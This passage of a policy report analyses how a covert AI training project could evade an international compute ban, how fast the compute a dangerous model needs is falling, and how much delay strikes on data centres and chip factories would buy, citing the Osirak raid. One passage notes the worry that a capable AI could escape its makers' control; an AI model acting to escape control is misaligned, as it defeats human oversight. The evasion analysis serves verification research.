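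Training on home computers has so far worked only on a small scale. The start-up Pluralis Research used a network of volunteers to train a model of 7.5 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B. A home computer can't hold a large model, so the network has to split it into many parts and pass data between them constantly, over connections that typically send about 60 Mbit/s. Cruz lists the use of consumer machines as the last of four steps that the Orion project has yet to take. Folding@home's peak suggests that volunteers could supply enough computing power for a model like GPT-4, but its tasks were largely independent of one another, and training is much harder to divide.

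A volunteer network would also be public, because it has to recruit. A government could avoid that by buying the machines itself and putting them in its own offices, but it would need many more nodes and training would be very inefficient. If it succeeded, there would be no site worth bombing and probably no gap in the chip register to reveal the project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Rahman's results suggest that runs at MIRI's limit already are, if they use data-centre chips in small groups. With gaming computers, this seems unlikely within a decade unless the compute needed for a dangerous model falls greatly.

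## How fast the compute needed is falling

The size of every site discussed so far depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling. Three trends are easy to confuse. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less computation, newer chips do more computation per watt, and companies charge less for an answer of a given quality. The first two reduce how large a covert site has to be. Prices are the easiest to measure, but they are a poor guide to the size of a training site.

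### Less computation for the same ability

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach it. If the amount drops to a third within a year, the yearly gain is 3, which means the required compute halves every seven and a half months. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, used noisy benchmark results to estimate a halving time of about 2 to 22 months. Those limits correspond to yearly gains of 64 and 1.46, so the estimate is compatible with anything from slow to extremely fast progress.

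In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the limit in MIRI's draft, and they left out reinforcement learning, which has contributed a lot to recent progress.

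Much higher figures come from comparing finished models. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how much less compute is needed each year to match an existing ability, which is close to what a covert project would be trying to do. It finds a median 16-fold reduction per year and a mean of between 44-fold and 60-fold, so a few extreme cases probably pull the mean up. Commenters on the post object that newer models often reason at length before they answer, so some of the compute saved in training is instead used when the model runs. A covert project would have to supply that compute too.

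### What OpenAI's loss figures add

The newest data concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's prediction error is called its loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

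In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with 2.7 years at the old one.

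The steeper fall in loss does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster, because loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods, and the loss curve alone cannot separate the two. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the break occurred because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity. If so, part of the steep fall came from clearing a backlog, which the company can do only once.

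Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output. Loss also omits a large part of training. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

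Better methods may still account for much of the recent speed-up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR who considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of it. Estimates that stop in 2025 could therefore be too low for 2026, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

### More computation per watt

Doubling the work a chip does per unit of electricity halves the power a site needs, and the heat it gives off, for the same computation. A reasonable working figure is that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, doubling every 18 months. The sites described earlier suggest that this is generous. A cluster of H100s needs about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.86 kW per H100-equivalent, so it does 1.7 times as much computation per watt. If its chips are two or three years newer, efficiency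 improved by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3 a year. Switching to shorter number formats could bring the figure closer to 1.6, since an H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

Counting raw operations may understate how useful new chips are. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, and new hardware has improved both. This matters for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model.

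A covert project gets these gains only if it can still get new chips. A great power could make them in its own factories, but a sales ban would prevent a small holdout from getting them.

### Why prices fall faster

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

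The rate varies widely around the average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), uses five benchmarks and data since 2023. Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

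Other estimates are roughly similar. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites work showing that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

These are prices for running a finished model, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it, for example by training a small model for longer than is ideal. The price of an answer then falls while the training site gets bigger. Prices also depend on cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and investors' willingness to cover losses, which one of Roodman and Bye's readers thought could explain part of the trend. If cheaper chips accounted for a factor of 1.5 and thinner margins for a factor of 2, better methods would explain a factor of only about 4.3 out of the total 13, and some of those methods would help with running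 models but not with training them.

Prices can also understate how fast the compute needed is falling. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute may be getting more expensive, as one would expect if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips. The price of an answer would then fall more slowly than the compute needed to produce it.

### How quickly a site could shrink

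Suppose a project needs a power supply of P₀ today to train a certain model in a certain time. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor *a* each year, and chips do *h* times as much work per watt each year, then:

power needed after t years = P₀ ÷ (a × h)ᵗ

The servers for 100,000 H100s draw 130 MW, and satellite searches have reliably found undisguised sites only above about 10 MW. The project's power needs must fall 13-fold to reach that threshold. With *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.6, they fall 4.8-fold a year, so this takes about 1.6 years. If the project cannot buy new chips, *h* = 1 and it takes about 2.3 years, after which the project would need around 7,700 H100s instead of 100,000.

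The value *a* = 3 is only an illustration. The measurements give a much wider range:

| Basis for the yearly gain from better methods | a | Years to 10 MW with improving chips (h = 1.6) | Years to 10 MW with existing chips (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.46 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Illustration | 3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
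| Catching up, median | 16 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Catching up, top of the range for the mean | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Mistaking the 13-fold price fall for algorithmic progress would give a figure of exactly one year. The true figure for a project with a fixed stock of chips could be several times longer, but few plausible values give a coalition much time. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a 130 MW project would need only 3 MW after ten years, and MIRI expects its agreement to last for decades.

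The result is also sensitive to the starting point. A state that disguised its site well might already hide more than 10 MW, and a project that trained for twice as long would need half the power. But a project that needed as much compute as Colossus 2 supplies would start at 946 MW, and with *a* = 3 and no new chips it would take a little over four years to reach 10 MW.

The number of possible violators grows as the required site shrinks. At Epoch AI's construction costs, a site for 100,000 H100s costs about $5.7 billion. A site a thirteenth that size would cost around $440 million, which many more governments and companies could afford. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspections of declared chips to keep working as sites shrink, because inspectors check each chip individually, but they expect enforcement to become more expensive.

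Legal limits on training compute also have to fall as the compute needed falls. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. MIRI's ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷. If a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today is dangerous, and the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year (*a* = 3), then 6.3 years from now a state could train an equally capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP. At *a* = 10, it could do so three years from now.

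### A fixed danger or a moving frontier

The formula describes the compute needed to repeat something that is already possible, but the leading companies keep building more capable models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Part of this gain comes from more hardware. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. *The Price of Progress* finds that running frontier models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance falls.

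A hidden project with a fixed stock of chips would therefore improve but still fall behind. If the open laboratories quadrupled their compute each year, the ratio of their compute to the project's would grow 64-fold in three years, even if the project benefited from every new method.

How reassuring this is depends on why the hidden model is dangerous. If the worry is that a state could use it to dominate its rivals, a project that falls further behind each year is less of a threat, and the rivals' own AI may help defend them. But a better model elsewhere doesn't matter if the worry is that a sufficiently capable AI would escape its makers' control. MIRI's draft is meant to address this second worry. Because it would also halt the open laboratories, every improvement in methods would bring the hidden project closer to the frontier.

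### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods help large models far more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. The design might raise efficiency by a factor of 1.1 for a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 for one of 10²⁵ FLOP. A covert project that used such methods to shrink its training run and save power would therefore lose some of the efficiency gain that made the smaller run possible.

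Such methods also inflate measurements of progress. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2026 methods might match just 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training with the 2025 methods, a gain of 2.5. That is the right figure for a project whose compute cannot grow. At that yearly rate, and with existing chips, the facility it would need would take 2.8 years to shrink to 10 MW instead of 2.1.

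Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure progress every few months, as they probably do. But a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If 90% of the growth behind a threefold yearly gain disappeared, the remaining gain would be 1.12 times a year, and the power needed would take 23 years to fall to 10 MW. The forecast therefore depends heavily on this share, which nobody has measured well.

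The objection is weaker at the sizes that matter most for satellite searches. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A cluster one-thirteenth as large can perform almost 5 × 10²⁵ in the same time, more than twice what OpenAI used for GPT-4, so it would keep most of the benefit of methods that work at that scale. A project that tried to shrink to a few hundred chips would lose more of that benefit.

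Research also needs compute, because developers have to test their ideas. Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that progress in algorithms might be much slower if the scale of training could not increase. In a long shutdown imagined by an AI Futures Project author, the covert project improved its methods by a factor of 10 to 100 in about a decade. That is a factor of only 1.26 to 1.58 per year, and at that rate it would take 6 to 11 years to reduce the power needed from 130 MW to 10 MW. But the calculation starts from today's research workforce, which AI systems are changing. Davidson estimates that they have already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a shortage of compute. A hidden project could keep using them after an agreement began.

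### Methods, models and data from elsewhere

If other researchers keep publishing, a covert project can copy their methods and avoid using compute on the experiments that failed. Patel and Han's result makes this more worrying, because most of the gain they measured came from better data, and a project can download a public collection of text that others have already filtered.

It could also steal a finished model. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. The thief would then need only enough compute to adapt the model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart list the security of model files among the things governments should start work on early. MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP for the same reason, but on its own assumptions 16 H100s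 could do that in about ten weeks.

A state could improve a stolen model by training it further. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared freely downloadable models whose pretraining was equally good. Newer ones scored better because developers had improved the later stages of training, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a state that could not carry out a new pretraining run might still make considerable progress with an old model.

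Distillation is a slower route that doesn't require theft. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model learns from worked solutions it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Inspectors could restrict access to the stronger model, but its answers are ordinary text and are very hard to trace once collected.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Their developers used far more hardware than that to train them, but a state that hid only a small cluster would start from an existing model. The compute needed to train a model from scratch therefore overstates how much the state would have to hide.

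### Whether to restrict research as well as compute

If an agreement limited only compute, each new method that reduced the compute needed would weaken the limit. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about what to do, and one argued that limits on large clusters would give people more time but might not prevent extinction, because researchers who could still publish freely would probably find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted to confine advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and to punish anyone who spread it. The United States has long restricted publication about military radar and nuclear weapons. The reader also noted that Google had freely published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success.

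Another reader thought governments would be much better at controlling physical objects, such as chips, factories and lithography machines, than at controlling ideas. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that seems only to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that it also makes the AI smarter. By the time American officials have raised the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The reader doubted that controls on ideas could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. With *a* = 3 and no new chips, halving the rate of progress would extend the time to 10 MW from 2.3 years to 4.7.

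A third participant proposed cutting the supply of compute and letting research continue. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, so their work would slow without anyone policing it. This participant guessed that in many cases the policy would gain 15 to 30 years.

Each of Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under three hours on MIRI's assumptions. No chip register could prevent research at that scale. A cap on compute would mainly block discoveries that need large runs, so its effect on research depends on how much progress comes from such discoveries, which is still unsettled.

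In the scenario *AI 2040*, governments regulate research to slow algorithmic progress and let most improvement come from additional hardware, while developers have to publish their methods. Publication reduces the reward for inventing a method, since competitors can copy it at once, and lets outsiders judge whether it is safe. Critics replied that being first would still be valuable. According to one commenter, a member of the scenario's team has since accepted that regulation, not openness, would have to cause most of the slowdown.

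When developers publish everything, a hidden project's methods improve as fast as everyone else's. If they keep their research secret, the project has to rely on its own discoveries and what it can steal. But secrecy would restrain the United States and China less. The reader who proposed secrecy wanted each country's officials and researchers to be constantly present in the other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method and could use it in secret.

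MIRI's draft restricts some kinds of AI research as well as training, but no published estimate settles whether that would be enough to slow the fall in required compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans on that fall as a question for future work.

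## How much delay a successful strike would buy

An attacker can destroy chips, but the owner keeps any that survive, its copies of trained models and what its researchers have learned. The delay is how much later the owner trains a dangerous model than it would have without the strike. This can be much shorter than the time needed to repair the site, because the work can continue elsewhere.

### A model of attacks on American and Chinese compute

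The most detailed estimate comes from a quantitative model that one researcher built in 2026, to test whether the United States and China could hold back each other's AI by destroying compute. It has four parts:

1. **A target.** The attacker wants to prevent the other side from training an AI of a certain ability, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. The target is an amount of "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles the effective compute of every chip.
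2. **A forecast of each country's compute.** China starts with about 14% of the world total and has 9% by the time of the attack, because the researcher assumes that the United States will partly close off imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. **A link from compute to better methods**, which the researcher took from the AI Futures Project. Developers need chips to run experiments, and also to run the AI systems that increasingly do the research, so losing chips slows the improvement of methods.
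4. **The attack**, which lowers the forecast of compute. The delay is the difference between the dates on which the country reaches the target with and without the attack.

In the model, extensive attacks delayed the target by roughly one to five years. When the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, no combination gained more than three years. The model's user chooses what percentage of a country's compute the attacker destroys, so these results assume that the attacker can find and hit the sites.

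### Hitting data centres, chip factories or both

Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute by attacking its largest data centres caused very little delay. Factories produce more computing power each year than the year before, so most of the compute a country will have in a few years does not exist yet.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a country's computing capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year, about the recent growth rate of worldwide sales. If a share *s* of its chips survives an attack, and a share *p* of the planned new chips still arrives, then after *t* years it has:

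compute = present stock × [s + p × (2.5ᵗ − 1)]

The table gives the number of years by which its compute would lag behind the original plan, if the factories stayed closed throughout:

| What the attacker destroys | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips, once | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 90% of chip production | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
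| Both, plus 90% of the new chips that still arrive | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

These are lags in compute, and the lag in AI progress may be quite different, but the strike model has a similar pattern. The maximum delay from attacking the factories was nearly ten times as long as from attacking the data centres. Ten or fewer factories make and package the most advanced chips. The researcher assumed that destroying those of TSMC and of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if the makers of memory chips and lithography machines were left undamaged.

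Attacking factories and data centres together did not raise the maximum delay much, but the attack stayed useful for longer. Attacking only the factories achieves little once a country has installed most of the chips it needs, whereas destroying those chips as well makes it depend on the factories again. In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroyed 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever came online each month, indefinitely. This was much more effective, because the factories produced few chips and most of those were destroyed on arrival.

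Even the less extreme attacks would be very large operations. The researcher conservatively estimates several dozen targets, and a single target might require separate attacks on several data halls or grid connections. China would have the harder task because the United States has far more sites, China's forces are less able to reach them, and the Taiwanese factories China would have to destroy also make the Nvidia chips it imports and smuggles.

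### Three ways to recover

Rebuilding is the most obvious way to recover, and it accounts for the shrinking lag in the first row of the table. A country can also give its surviving chips to a single project and keep improving its methods.

Concentration works well because research speeds up less than in proportion to compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development under an agreement, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. This implies that a project left with a tenth of its chips would still work at about a third of its old speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that, once AI systems do the research, ten times the compute makes it about five times as fast (cited in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*). On that estimate, the project would slow to about a fifth of its old speed.

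In the strike model, a government that concentrates its compute gives 90% of what survives to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses its whole share for research. Suppose that company held a fifth of the country's compute before the attack, an invented figure, and used 63% of it for research, the share the researcher assumed at the outset. Its research would have used 12.6% of the national total. After an attack that destroyed 90% of the country's compute, the company would receive 9% of the old total. By the square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock*, its research would continue at about 85% of its earlier pace.

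Concentrating the country's compute in one company nearly cancelled the effect of attacking both factories and data centres, and it could make an attack on the factories alone backfire. If the leading company's share rose from 12.6% to 90%, the same invented figure as before, it would still have slightly more compute three years later than if nobody had attacked. The researcher's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the US government into concentrating American compute. A government could do this without being attacked, so the attack backfires only if it is what persuades the government to act.

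Recovery through better methods is the hardest kind to prevent, because researchers can test many new ideas on the surviving hardware. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to MAIM partly because sabotage would hardly stop the advances that don't depend on big clusters in particular places. Forethought adds that a state expecting an attack could copy its models and research out of the data centres beforehand, and would then start rebuilding with a lead over everyone else.

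### Early attacks buy more time

An attack soon after AI systems begin to automate research would cause a longer delay than the same attack shortly before AI surpasses top human experts. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a scenario in which compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In that scenario, the first half of the progress toward surpassing top human experts takes about 15 months, and the second half takes about three.

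Suppose an attack holds research compute to a tenth of its planned level from then on. If it comes at the beginning, the whole path takes about 33 months instead of 18, a delay of 15 months. If it comes at the halfway point, the second half takes eight months instead of three, a delay of five months.

An attack would be most useful before AI systems have shown dangerous abilities, but few governments would risk a war with a nuclear power at that stage. By the time the evidence is convincing, the other side may have most of the hardware it needs. MIRI's rule about unregistered clusters would avoid part of this problem, but members would still have to decide that a violation justified an attack.

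In the default trajectory of the scenario *AI 2040*, AI goes from beating the top human experts in every field to superintelligence in only two months, as hardlyworking1 notes in *Executive summary*. An attacker who needed several weeks to confirm a report and prepare a strike would use up much of that time.

In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, so that each can quickly and easily destroy the other's if the deal collapses. Forethought doubts that this would be quick enough. The scenario's stock of compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, which by the AI Futures Project's estimate would make an uncontrolled burst of AI research 25 times as fast. A year's progress would then take about two weeks, and an attack a few days late might come after the important work was done. The attacker would also have to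 destroy the chip factories and the robots able to build new ones, or the other side could quickly replace its data centres.

### How the answer depends on the assumptions

The short delays depend heavily on the assumption that AI will soon speed up its own development. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption. It uses METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If increasing compute caused this growth, and AI research never becomes self-sustaining, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of task length.

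On this view, slower compute growth alone, without any attack, postpones AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Destroying the chip factories should then delay a country considerably longer than the strike model suggests. But the calculation uses data from before the rapid progress of 2026, and AI systems already do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. The assumption that AI research will speed itself up looks more reasonable now than it did when the calculation was made, though nobody knows how far this can go without more chips.

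The strike model assumes that the damaged country keeps building data centres on its original schedule. If that is wrong, the delay would be longer than estimated. The researcher admits that private investors and insurers would probably be reluctant to pay for buildings that a foreign power had threatened to bomb, and Amazon's decision to give up on one of its damaged zones in the UAE suggests the same. A government could pay instead, but replacing the servers and networks for one gigawatt of computing would cost about $26 billion at Epoch AI's prices. The government would also be competing for chips during a war that had closed most of the factories that make them.

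The model also covers only attacks on compute. Prolonged power cuts or the loss of key staff could lengthen the delay, but survivors of an attack would probably move their work into dispersed, hardened facilities under military control, which would make a second attack harder. The model also assumes that the attacker can destroy 90% of new compute every month because it always has enough weapons and knows where the sites are. A great power would be unlikely to allow either.

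### A small holdout under an embargo

The most important assumption for a treaty is that the target is a great power. A small country that refuses to join has no chip factories to reopen, so a working embargo would cut its chip supply without an attack, much as bombing TSMC would cut the United States' supply.

Suppose such a state has 100,000 H100s and is about to start a run that would take 100 days. An attack destroys some of them and no replacements arrive. The last column below assumes that better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, and that the state chooses the best moment to start:

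| Share of chips destroyed | Chips left | Years to finish with today's methods | Years to finish if methods keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 27 | 4.0 |

The delay depends heavily on the last few per cent of the chips. Destroying 90% of them would gain less than three years even if methods stopped improving, because the state could train for longer on the rest. Destroying 99% would effectively end the project unless methods improved quickly, because training on the rest would take 27 years and most of those chips would fail long before then. A coalition would therefore need to know about nearly all of the state's chips, including any at other sites. Sellers' records would help, but they would not include chips smuggled in earlier.

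The embargo also has to be much tighter than existing export controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about 17,000 a month since the controls began. At that rate, a state that lost 90,000 H100s would replace them in a little over five months. At a tenth of that rate, replacement would take more than four years. A small, closely watched country would attract fewer dealers than China's huge market does, but it might have a great power as its patron. If China supplied a holdout with chips from its own factories, the coalition would again be dealing with a great power.

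### Osirak and what Iraq did next

No state has tried to stop another's AI programme by force, so the closest test of these estimates is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had begun operating. Scholars still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb.

The favourable view is that Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb by a long time. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the attack had gained up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, thought it had only delayed Iraq, but for long enough that the country had no bomb before the Gulf War of 1991, and that the sanctions and inspections after the war then permanently stopped Iraq from getting one.

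Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the strike on the Osiraq reactor had little to delay. A bomb needs at least 5 kg of plutonium. Israel estimated that the reactor could have produced about 8 kg a year, enough for a bomb in under eight months. The CIA estimated about 1 kg a year, which would have meant five years, and the US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years was most likely. Even these estimates apply only if nobody noticed the plutonium being diverted. Diverting it would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods past French technicians who were always present, and France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it found out.

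Iraq's response to the Osirak strike reduced whatever delay Israel had gained. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the country's main nuclear centre, and by 1987 Iraq was working on the weapon itself. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

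Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about Iraq's intentions before the attack. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarises Braut-Hegghammer as describing a drifting programme whose political support was "inconsistent at best". If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the attack created much of the danger it was meant to remove, but if Saddam had already ordered a weapon, some of the later effort might have come anyway.

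France's refusal to replace the reactor also made a difference, since Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for a new one. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, partly with the calutrons that inspectors found in 1991. A small AI holdout would have fewer alternatives if its suppliers refused to sell, because it could not build advanced chips in a workshop. It could still try to steal a finished model or train on gaming computers.

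*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief for *International Security*, suggests that the effect of such attacks depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find a willing supplier, while a state that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster and may want the weapon more than before. A state that imports chips resembles the first case and a state that makes them resembles the second, but the pattern rests on very few cases. The brief counts only three targeted attacks on nuclear facilities: a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Osirak in 1981, and Al Kibar in Syria in 2007.
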